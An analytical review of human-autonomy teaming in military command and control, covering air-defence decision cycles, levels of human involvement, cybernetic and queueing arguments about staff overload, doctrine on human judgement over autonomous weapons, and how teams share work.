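# Human-autonomy teaming in military command and control: complexity, time pressure and reliable teamwork

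## What command and control is, and what it means to team with a machine

In human-autonomy teaming, people and software agents depend on one another to reach a shared goal, and the software has its own role. Armed forces want it chiefly for command and control (C2). The term covers both the exercise of authority over military forces and the people, procedures and systems through which commanders exercise it. Human-autonomy teaming draws on older research on how human teams coordinate and on how people work with automatic machinery. Researchers still disagree about how much of this research applies to software that makes choices.

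The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6*, a 1996 manual that remains in force, quote a Pentagon definition of a command and control (C2) system that includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel. By this definition, a rule about who may order a missile launch is part of the system, as is the console that transmits the order.

### One crew and its decisions

A small air-defence crew protects an airfield with a radar and a few missile launchers. The radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, which might be an airliner, a friendly fighter on its way home or a bomber. To identify it, the crew check its speed, height and course, and send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Whoever holds the authority then decides whether to fire, and the launcher operators carry out the decision. At 250 metres a second, roughly an airliner's cruising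 speed, the aircraft would cover the 60 kilometres in four minutes, and a missile at three times that speed would take eighty seconds.

Other people settled much of this decision before the aircraft appeared. An air-defence plan for the whole theatre sets the criteria for telling friend from foe and the weapons-control status, according to the unofficial military glossary Honest MOS. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A general who changes the status from tight to free therefore changes how the crew will respond to an ambiguous aircraft.

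Detecting, identifying, deciding and acting make up a local version of the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in a series of briefings. The Marine Corps manual *MCDP 6* explains the cycle in its chapter *Command and Control Theory*. Observing means taking in information about one's own forces, the surroundings and the enemy. Orienting means using estimates, assumptions and judgements to turn that information into a coherent mental image. The decision may be an immediate reaction or a deliberate plan. Acting includes passing the decision on, supervising its execution and watching the results, which feed the next round of observation. Orientation is the hard part for the air-defence crew, because a radar echo doesn't identify its source and a person or a machine has to do so. According to the manual, the purpose of the cycle is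 to reach and carry out effective decisions faster than an adversary, so a staff that doubles its speed gains little if the enemy has done the same.

The crew, the fighter controllers and the headquarters above them use a shared operating picture to make sure they are all talking about the same aircraft. This is a common display that shows each detected object as a "track" with a number, a position and a label. Software such as the US military's Maven Smart System now assembles pictures of this kind from many sources. Because everyone uses the same picture, a wrong label on a track reaches them all at once. A shared picture differs from situation awareness, which is a person's ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Two officers can look at the same screen and expect different things to happen.

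At higher levels of command, staffs work on courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which forces do what, when and in what order. One plan might move the battery to the port tonight, while another might leave it at the airfield and cover the port with fighters. A staff usually prepares several plans and compares them before the commander picks one.

### Hypercomplex and time-compressed work

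Two terms for what makes such work difficult come from the study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts dates the field to the mid-1980s, when she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began their research at Berkeley on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear power station. The safety of these operations was puzzling because, as *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998) notes, most studies of complex and hazardous work under severe time pressure had concluded that such organisations would eventually fail spectacularly.

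*Research in nearly failure-free, high-reliability organizations* (Roberts and Rousseau, 1989) defined the main characteristics of these organizations. The list researchers took from it includes tight coupling (a change in one part quickly affects the others), large numbers of decision makers, hypercomplexity (an extreme variety of components, systems and levels) and compressed time (cycles of major activity last seconds). Hypercomplexity and compressed time matter most for C2.

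Slightly looser definitions of both terms are more useful for military staffs. Work is hypercomplex when it involves so many interacting people, systems and levels that no single member can follow the whole. It is time-compressed when it requires major decisions within seconds or minutes, with little chance to check or reverse them. The point about reversal comes from *Investigating voice in action teams*, which describes the work of emergency and surgical crews as highly pressed for time and their actions as usually irreversible. It applies to military work too, because a missile launch is at least as hard to reverse as giving a patient the wrong drug.

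Complexity and time pressure can occur separately. A corps staff planning a river crossing deals with thousands of people and vehicles but may have two days. An isolated battery may have one minute and very little to keep track of. Problems arise when the two conditions combine, as when the battery is part of a network of radars, ships, fighters and civil air traffic, and its crew has four minutes to understand a situation that no one sees in full. High-reliability organisations have methods for this, such as passing authority in a crisis to whoever knows most.

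### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguishes autonomy from automation by self-direction. Automation performs a narrow task that a designer has programmed in advance, and has no authority over the conditions in which it runs. Autonomy can respond to situations its designers did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions. In the review's example, a pilot sets an autopilot much as one presses a button in a lift, but would balk at a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot does one predictable thing that the pilot can easily verify, while the drone will have to make choices that nobody can check beforehand.

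The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by a committee of the US scientific advisory body, defines autonomy differently, in terms of whom a system is independent from and what it can do independently. By this definition, a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault shows high autonomy, although it follows a fixed rule. By the standard of Lyons and colleagues, it is automation. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The spacecraft has only self-sufficiency.

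Autonomy, in the sense useful for teaming, is software's capacity to choose among actions within set bounds. By this definition, a weapon that fires on anything crossing a preset threshold of speed and bearing is only automated, even if it kills without human involvement. The boundary between automation and autonomy is not sharp, and Lyons and colleagues accept that it is partly subjective, because all such machines run on algorithms.

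Systems also differ in how much of a decision they leave to a person. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and people either cannot intervene or cannot do so in time. Sheridan and Verplank's much older scale has ten levels, from a machine that does only what its operator orders to one that makes every decision.

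An experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* shows what the intermediate steps look like. Participants monitored four software agents on a mission to find targets, under four arrangements:

- Manual: the agents detected objects, and the person worked out whether each was friendly, neutral or enemy.
- Advice: the agents also suggested a type.
- Consent: an agent marked the type, and the person confirmed or changed it.
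- Veto: the agent's mark stood unless the person changed it.

The first three keep a human in the loop. Veto puts the human on it.

These positions apply to single functions, so a whole weapon system can occupy several of them. Air-defence software may label tracks with no human review while an officer must approve each launch. The officer is in the loop for firing but relies on a label that nobody checked. Time matters just as much, since an operator with only three seconds to use a veto is on the loop in name only. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group therefore defined meaningful control as requiring that a person have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Pentagon policy is looser than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. Its 2012 directive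 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service interprets as requiring broad involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not real-time control.

### What makes a team

Researchers commonly define a team as two or more individuals who share goals, have their own roles and depend on one another. Interdependence is the most important of these criteria. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies point out that none of them is a teammate. Reporting separately to the same superior and receiving separate orders does not alone make people a team either.

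*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a finer scale of interdependence from organisational psychology. Interdependence is pooled when members contribute without interacting, sequential when one must act before another can, reciprocal when two go back and forth, and intensive when all work on the problem together. An air-defence crew's work is mostly sequential on a quiet day. An ambiguous track can make it more intensive, because each new fact one member finds changes what the others should look for.

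Team members also need some basis for relying on each other. Lyons and colleagues define trust as willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome, and by that definition a crew can trust too much. It needs calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable a teammate or tool is in the case at hand. Suppose a program labels scheduled airliners correctly 99 times in 100 but small aircraft without transponders only 6 times in 10. A well-calibrated crew acts on the airliner labels and checks the small-aircraft labels. An average accuracy figure would not help it decide which labels to check. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, lists trust calibration among the reported problems of military users, along with poor monitoring, situation awareness and transparency.

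Researchers set different thresholds for when software counts as a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) required people to work interdependently towards a common goal with at least one autonomous agent, which had to have a unique role and a degree of self-government, or "agency". It found 76 studies that qualified. O'Neill's slides on the review, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, call this definition a "line in the sand" that the field needed because authors were confusing teaming with ordinary automation. The most important criterion, agency, is vague. O'Neill's slides require a "degree of agency", while McNeese's slides, *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, require a "significant" degree, and neither gives a measure. O'Neill leaves open whether the criteria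 are enough to tell a teammate from a tool.

Lyons and colleagues require more: agency, communication, a way to convey intent, shared mental models (compatible expectations about the task and about each other) and interdependence. They also give weight to how people perceive the technology, citing a study in which about a third of workers regarded the "intelligent" technology they used as a teammate. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is stricter still and reserves the term for the closest interdependence combined with social bonding. The National Academies use a functional test, under which an AI system must be capable of interdependence in its operations and have some autonomy in carrying them out. This test suits C2 best because whether a crew feels comradeship towards its software is a poor guide to whether the software will pass on the right track in time.

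Experimenters have used the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli examined 53 papers and found one "team" made up of a person and a face-recognition program at a building entrance, and another made up of two people and an AI carrying out aerial reconnaissance. Across 54 studies, the AI advised in 32 and managed others in 2, while humans managed in 20 and advised in 4. In 18 studies, a person's job was to accept or reject a recommendation. Much of the evidence on human-AI teams therefore concerns AI advisers and may not apply to a crew in which software fills a post.

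### The dispute over "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate". He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, and expects users to be deceived and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) explains his concern that talk of teammates implies agency is spread over the group, leaving nobody sure who answers for a decision. Such talk may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking.

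The National Academies committee concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of its criteria for an effective teammate, but it defends the word partly as a standard for designers to build towards. It argues that a military team can include non-human members, since armed forces have long worked with animals. After an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones in interdependent roles, and the dogs were useful even though they don't search the way people do. The committee also argues that more capable technology needs more coordination, which is the subject of research on teams. It says machines can be team members without being equals, and that humans should be in charge because they are legally and morally accountable and perform better when they stay engaged.

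This is a good answer to the objection that the word makes no sense for a machine, but it is weaker on responsibility. It addresses where accountability ought to lie, while Shneiderman worries about where it will end up. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated the human as more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 11 points on the study's scale. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not explain the effect. If military inquiries follow the same pattern, the greater danger is that an operator with three seconds to veto a bad decision will be held responsible for all of it, rather than that nobody will be held responsible. Calling the software a supertool would not give the operator more time to decide.

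The case for teaming rests on findings about human teams. Baker, Day and Salas (2006), in *Teamwork as an Essential Component of High-Reliability Organizations*, argue that organisations in hazardous settings cannot reach high reliability without teamwork. Advocates of human-autonomy teaming extend this argument to teams that include software, and expect them to do better than people or machines alone, especially when uncertainty is high. Lyons and colleagues cite novice chess players who beat masters with a program's help, though this example is weaker now that the best programs gain little from a human partner. The National Academies committee judges that the advantage depends on whether people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input and control it in time.

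The claim to be tested is that complex military work done under time pressure needs reliable teamwork between people and machines. The claim would be wrong if crews did as well using good software only as a tool. Even if it were right, it would be of little use if the teamwork held up in training but failed in the four minutes a crew had to identify an aircraft.

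## The theoretical case that complexity and speed overwhelm a human staff

The case for putting software on a command team starts from the claim that a human staff, however able, falls behind when a situation is too complex or changes too fast. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, implies a limit on what any controller can achieve. Queueing theory predicts how long work will be delayed when it arrives almost as fast as people can clear it. An argument from the sociology of accidents about who in an organisation should make decisions implies that some organisations have no right way to assign them.

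### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived a limit on control from a game. One player represents disturbances to the system and picks a row of a table. The other represents the controller, who sees the row and picks a column, aiming for a particular letter where the two cross. No letter may appear twice in a column, so one response never gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. With nine rows and three columns, the controller cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than three different letters. With r rows and c columns the minimum is r/c, so the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to get the same letter every time. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct states a thing can take.

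Ashby points out that his law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment. It follows from how letters can be arranged in a table, so no new machine can break it. Applying it to a battlefield, however, requires showing that the battlefield is like the table. An air-defence crew that can only fire or hold fire may still cope with aircraft arriving at thousands of combinations of speed, height and course, because holding fire gives the same good result for most of them. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) allows for this by stating that a system must be at least as complex as the behaviours to which it has to react differently.

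Ashby set his readers an exercise in which a general faces an army of ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not counter every manoeuvre, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. However clever he is, the capacity of the channels in and out of headquarters limits how much of the enemy's manoeuvring he can counter.

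Ashby lists several ways that real generals cope with the limit on their capacity. A commander can accept less complete control, or add capacity, such as by letting divisional commanders handle their own opponents. He may also find that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. Airliners, for example, keep to known routes and transmit a code, so a crew needn't work out what each one is from scratch. Finally, he can control in two stages. Ashby imagines twenty men who must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't do it by hand, but they may manage it by maintaining air-conditioners that do. Seventy years later, this is roughly what advocates of autonomy want from it.

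Popular versions of the law also tend to leave out buffering, a system's capacity to absorb a shock without responding to it. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn subtract a term for buffering and reject the stronger claim that a controller must always match the variety it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which copes with a fairly complex environment although it can only raise or lower its rate of random movement. Hardened shelters buffer an airfield by absorbing some attacks that nobody identified in time.

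*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) extends the law of requisite variety to every scale and describes a trade-off between the freedom of the parts and the freedom of the whole. If every battery chooses its own targets, the force can respond in many small ways but has trouble massing its fire. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) applies the same reasoning to elite military units and concludes that variety alone isn't enough for good control.

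Norlander (2026), in *Cognitive Superiority*, draws the strongest military conclusion from the law. He argues that command systems which coordinate fixed components by a predefined model violate requisite variety and will fail catastrophically in a turbulent environment, and that only adaptive systems of people and machines can keep up. The claim about fixed models is plausible, since rules don't cover cases their writers never imagined. But Norlander doesn't measure the variety of either a battlefield or a staff. Requisite variety is also necessary for control but not sufficient, because an adaptive program can generate many responses without generating the right one. Nor does the law give a reason to prefer software to more officers, better rules or stronger fortifications.

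### A queue of radar tracks

Ashby's game assumes that the controller finishes his move before the outcome starts to form. A staff that has the right response but reaches it too late still fails, and queueing theory is a better tool for analysing such delays.

Suppose one officer identifies radar tracks, clears 30 an hour on average, and has to clear each within five minutes of its appearance. The simplest model of such a desk, M/M/1, has a single server, arrivals at random moments and clearing times that vary at random. If tracks arrive at an average rate λ and the officer clears them at an average rate μ, the probability that a track takes longer than t, waiting included, is

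P(T > t) = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

With rates per hour, five minutes is t = 1/12. The figures below are illustrative and describe no real unit.

| Situation | Arrivals per hour (λ) | Clearing rate per hour (μ) | Average time per track | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate load | 20 | 30 | 6 minutes | 43% |
| Heavy load | 27 | 30 | 20 minutes | 78% |
| Heavy load, with an aid | 27 | 60 | 1.8 minutes | 6% |
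| Aid that triples the items to review | 81 | 60 | grows without limit | eventually almost all |

At 20 arrivals an hour, the officer is busy two-thirds of the time, but 43% of tracks are late. Clearing times in the model vary so much that 8% of tracks would be late even if the officer were idle when each one arrived. The rest are late because they have to queue, since the officer can't use quiet periods to clear tracks that haven't arrived yet. At 27 arrivals an hour, the load is about a third higher and the average delay is more than three times as long.

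An aid that doubles the clearing rate reduces the share of late items from 78% to 6%. But if the aid also flags so many faint or doubtful objects that the officer has 81 items an hour to review, the backlog grows by about 21 an hour throughout the shift. The aid's benefit disappears at 57 items an hour, roughly double the original number, because the gap between the clearing and arrival rates is again three an hour and 78% of items are late. A second officer working from the same queue, without the aid, would cut lateness to about 13%, which is most of the aid's benefit. The model therefore supports adding capacity, but it doesn't show whether that capacity should come from an aid or from more staff.

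Some of the model's assumptions understate the delay and others overstate it. Attackers arrive together on purpose, which makes real queues worse than random arrivals suggest. Clearing times probably vary less than the model assumes, and if every track took exactly two minutes, the average delay at heavy load would be 11 minutes instead of 20. The formula assumes the officer takes tracks in order of arrival, but a sensible officer takes the fast inbound one first and lets the probable airliners wait. It also assumes the queue has reached a steady state, which takes something like half a day at 27 arrivals an hour, so an officer who starts with an empty screen does better than 78% for much of a shift. The formula also leaves out mistakes, which people make more often when they hurry.

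The same arithmetic applies to a popular division of labour, in which machines observe, orient and act at their own pace while a person makes the decision. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose this in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, to free the machines from the limits of "human throughput". They keep the decision with a person for accountability and consider handing it over an unacceptable exchange. But if the steps before the decision speed up and the decision doesn't, a queue forms at the decision. The arrangement works if the machines filter what reaches the person, but the person's decisions then depend heavily on what the machines filter out.

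### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different difficulty in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in high-risk technologies. He sorted systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling leaves no slack in which to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Complex systems need local discretion, because the people closest to a problem are best placed to work out what it is. Tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses, because there is no time to consult and one unit's improvisation disrupts the others. A system with both properties needs both local discretion and central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could supply them together. He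 concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, and that society should give some of them up.

In a missile battery, for example, only the crew can see that a track is behaving oddly, which is a reason to let them judge. But friendly fighters may be in the same airspace, and a launch that makes sense to the crew can be a disaster for the headquarters that sent the fighters.

The Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers were less pessimistic than Perrow because they had watched authority pass to whoever knew most and then return to the hierarchy. But the crews they studied drilled constantly, and no enemy was trying to disrupt the handover. Perrow offered no measure of complexity or coupling, which weakens his scheme because almost any system can look high on both after an accident.

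The usual military answer is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates choose the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago and finds that most real systems mix central and local authority. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army paper, says the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke made such a system work by training officers to predict one another's actions without talking.

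McDowell and colleagues hope software can do something similar. If every unit runs the same planning tool, units cut off from one another by jamming should still arrive at compatible plans. They illustrate this with a fictional major under rocket attack, whose tool offers a cautious plan and a bolder one. The bolder plan needs every unit to adopt it, but a battalion far to the west probably lacks the sensor data that would lead its own tool to propose it. A captain solves the problem by getting a short message through the jamming. The story shows that identical software produces identical answers only when units have similar information. When they do, a wrong assumption can spread to every unit at once. Such software could ease Perrow's dilemma by making local decisions fit together, but it could also tighten the coupling.

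### The arguments in military research

The US Army papers treat growing complexity and speed as premises. McDowell and colleagues explicitly assume that future operations will be more complex and will force the Army's planning process into ever shorter times, and that technology will outpace people if the two are combined as they are now. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) make the same assumptions and list open research questions, such as how human roles should change as time runs shorter and how a planning system should weigh conflicting feedback from several officers.

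Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that military decisions have already become too complex and dynamic for individuals to understand quickly and accurately on their own. That is surely right, but commanders don't work on their own. The paper describes how staffs cope by having subordinate commanders restate the mission to show they have understood it, and later explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. It also describes cases of failure. At Nasiriyah in 2003, communication between units broke down and an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit. At Goose Green in 1982, British forces struggled to judge their own progress. In Kunduz in 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital that they had failed to identify, killing 42 people. In none of these accounts was slow planning the main problem. People lacked information or didn't get it to those who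 needed it, and a faster planning tool would have helped only if it also delivered that information.

Army researchers McDowell and colleagues propose software that generates candidate courses of action and keeps revising them as reports arrive. They imagine staffs analysing hundreds of friendly and enemy plans. Their fictional staff sergeant, who evaluates such plans, finds it "a pretty intense job" because new ones keep coming. This matches the fourth row of the queueing table. The software would also compare plans and explain their risks, which would help staff clear them faster, so the outcome depends on whether the arrival rate or the clearing rate grows more. McDowell and colleagues also point out that much apparent waste in staff work, such as repetition and talking a plan through in groups, gives people the understanding and trust they need to act together, and that new technology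 often replaces those steps.

The argument from time is strongest for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. At 1,500 metres a second, such a weapon covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. The officer in the queueing example, who averages two minutes a track, would be late for about 72% of these weapons even with nothing else on the screen, so reducing the officer's workload would not help.

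Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre, take hypersonic weapons as their main case, but they would still have systems ask for human consent whenever time allows and proceed without it only when almost no time is left. They worry about "brittle" automation, which compensates for a fault until it suddenly can't. In their example, an uncrewed boat raises engine power to hold its position, which might be because of a strong current or a propeller fouled with seaweed. A supervisor who saw only that the boat was on station would not learn of the problem until the boat failed. They want the software to show how hard it is compensating. They acknowledge that their title question has no clear answer yet, and they propose experiments but report none.

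### Who sets the tempo

Deadlines in war, treated as fixed so far, are partly a choice. An aircraft's speed and the radar's range determine how long a staff has to identify a track, but when a staff must approve a list of buildings to bomb by noon, its own commander has usually set that deadline. When one side buys faster software, the other also has reason to match it, and both end up checking less without either gaining an advantage. Each purchase is reasonable given the other side's, but both sides would have been better off if neither had bought the software.

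The reply is that no commander can drop out of this race while adversaries stay in it. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that a military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. His claim depends on AI performing every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest, and he is most confident in the claim for the decisive opening engagements. US doctrine contains a milder version of this argument. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without publishing them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

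The reply is convincing for defence against a missile in flight, because the defender cannot extend the deadline by showing restraint. It also has force for strikes on a mobile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. It is much weaker for a building that will still be there tomorrow, where an extra hour of checking often does little harm. The reply does not show that whole campaigns must run at machine speed, because fuel, troops and ammunition take days to move however fast the software is. Defenders can sometimes gain time by placing a radar further forward, which gives earlier warning, or by building shelters that withstand a hit, which makes a late identification survivable.

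### Official commitments to human judgement

If neither side can safely slow down alone, there is a case for rules that bind both. The existing American rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, binds only the United States. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires reviews of whether the design of such weapons meets the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, but doesn't ban them. For a ship under missile attack, that standard might be met by an officer who switched on an automatic mode ten minutes earlier. The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

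The April doctrine points towards less human involvement. In its account, a human initiates actions today, while in future systems AI will initiate them and a human will monitor. It also cautions against relying on AI output without oversight. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the doctrine only if the official was describing the present, or if few decisions count as critical.

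Campaigners want the stricter standard of meaningful human control. The 2025 Army paper explains that, under this standard, pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, doesn't count as control. A crew can easily fall short of this when items queue up. An officer who had to keep up with 81 items an hour would have 44 seconds for each, and could approve them all without exercising any judgment.

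Hepworth and colleagues conclude that people should command machines rather than control them. Control assumes that the machines have little autonomy and that a person micromanages them, and in their view it gives up the military advantage. They propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. People set the intent, roles and constraints, then monitor progress while the machines choose the method. Norlander similarly argues that only humans command, while humans and machines both control. He considers the most important human oversight to be designating targets and the conditions for engaging them in advance.

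This is Ashby's two-stage control again. It deals with the queue because one order can cover a thousand tracks, but nobody checks the individual case. Mission command among people depends on trust in a subordinate's competence and on a shared understanding of the problem, which briefings back to the commander help to secure. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who sees that an order no longer makes sense can say so, and can be held responsible if he doesn't. Until software can at least report such problems dependably, its commander will have to foresee more than a commander of people does. Murray and colleagues would therefore keep a person at the point of decision and accept the delay.

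Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and no autonomy for AI in "major military actions". The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and added in the same remarks that whoever wins the AI race wins.

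TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor compliance. They have also yet to settle which actions are major. Bessent's wording would fit both an officer who approves each launch and one who set the weapons-control status that morning and was asleep when the battery fired. Meanwhile, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo setting its deadlines followed exactly two months later. The agreement as Bessent described it would not prevent the new command from using autonomous machines for actions that are not considered major.

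## How sharing work and expertise is meant to make a team reliable

A commitment to involve humans in a decision does not specify how people and software should share the work leading up to it. Advocates of human-autonomy teaming expect four mechanisms to make the team reliable: giving each task to whoever does it best, moving work away from an overloaded member, having members check one another, and sending each question to whoever knows the answer. Each mechanism depends on a condition that complexity or haste can undermine.

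### Dividing tasks by strength

In the simplest arrangement, a designer assigns each task to people or machines, depending on which do it better. Engineers call the list of what each does better a Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. In an air-defence crew, software might compare every track with the day's flight plans, while an officer works out why an aircraft has left its route.

An invented example shows where the benefit comes from. Software mislabels 1% of routine tracks and 30% of odd ones, while an officer mislabels 4% of routine tracks and 10% of odd ones. With 900 routine tracks and 100 odd ones, the software alone makes 39 errors and the officer alone makes 46. If the software takes the routine tracks and the officer takes the odd ones, they make 19 errors between them. But somebody has to sort the tracks before anyone knows what they are. If half of the odd tracks look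 routine and go to the software, the total rises to 29, which halves the team's advantage over the software alone.

The division depends on knowing in advance which member suits which case. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) point out in *Coactive Design* that the right member for a case changes with time and circumstances. They add an older objection from organisation theory, that once every task has an owner, nothing seems to be left to coordinate. The crew must still coordinate, however, because the officer's judgement of an odd track depends on what the software found, and what the software should look for next depends on what the officer suspects.

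The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers of process plants and flight decks tend to automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that has little to do with human strengths. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts more difficult.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The combination did better at creating content than at making decisions, and making decisions is most of what a command staff does. A team can fall short of the better member and still beat the unaided human, but the better member is the right standard for a commander who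 could simply let that member do the job.

### Moving work away from an overloaded member

A fixed division of work fails when one member suddenly has too much to do. The National Academies committee reviewed studies of military tactical teams in training, which found that the most successful teams communicated clearly and took on extra tasks when needed. Aircraft carriers have no room for spare departments, and Rochlin and colleagues describe two ways they provide backup instead. In "stressing the survivor", every unit normally works below capacity so that it can absorb the tasks of a unit that fails. Carriers also mobilise reserves, people who mainly do other jobs but have learned the one that needs covering.

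The queueing model shows how much spare capacity each officer needs to cover for the other. Suppose two officers each clear an average of 30 tracks an hour. If each normally receives 10 an hour and one drops out, the other receives 20, and each track takes an average of six minutes, including waiting time. If each normally receives 14, the remaining officer receives 28 and the average rises to half an hour. If each normally receives 16, the remaining officer receives 32, which is more than one person can clear, so the backlog grows for as long as the other is out. The safe arrangement therefore leaves both officers idle for two-thirds of a normal day, and someone trying to cut costs is likely to see that time as waste.

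Software is an attractive reserve because it doesn't get bored when idle. Researchers were testing the idea by the late 1970s, and Bainbridge reviewed their results. In one experiment, Chu and Rouse had a computer take over decisions when a person had one other item waiting while controlling by hand, or three while using an autopilot. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when managing a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator, so help seems to be most useful when the workload is high.

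Other results were less encouraging. Ephrath described a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Sinaiko observed that people let a computer assign the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is when the mechanism requires them to rely on it.

Moving work also depends on everyone knowing who currently has which task. If software takes over some of an officer's tracks without notifying the officer, both may work on one track and leave another untouched. Software that adjusts its own share must decide what to take and when. Johnson and colleagues consider this the main challenge for such systems, because it is hard to predict how a change will affect everything else. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they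 choose the moment, so a handover that starts only once the officer is overwhelmed may come too late to help.

### Cross-checking and common-cause error

When a jet lands on a carrier, its tail hook catches one of several cables stretched across the deck, and an engine below deck controls how hard the cable brakes. The crew must set the engine for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, while one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. According to Rochlin and colleagues, crews guard against this by having separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people listen in. Experienced crew members hardly follow the chatter, but they react almost at once when something doesn't fit.

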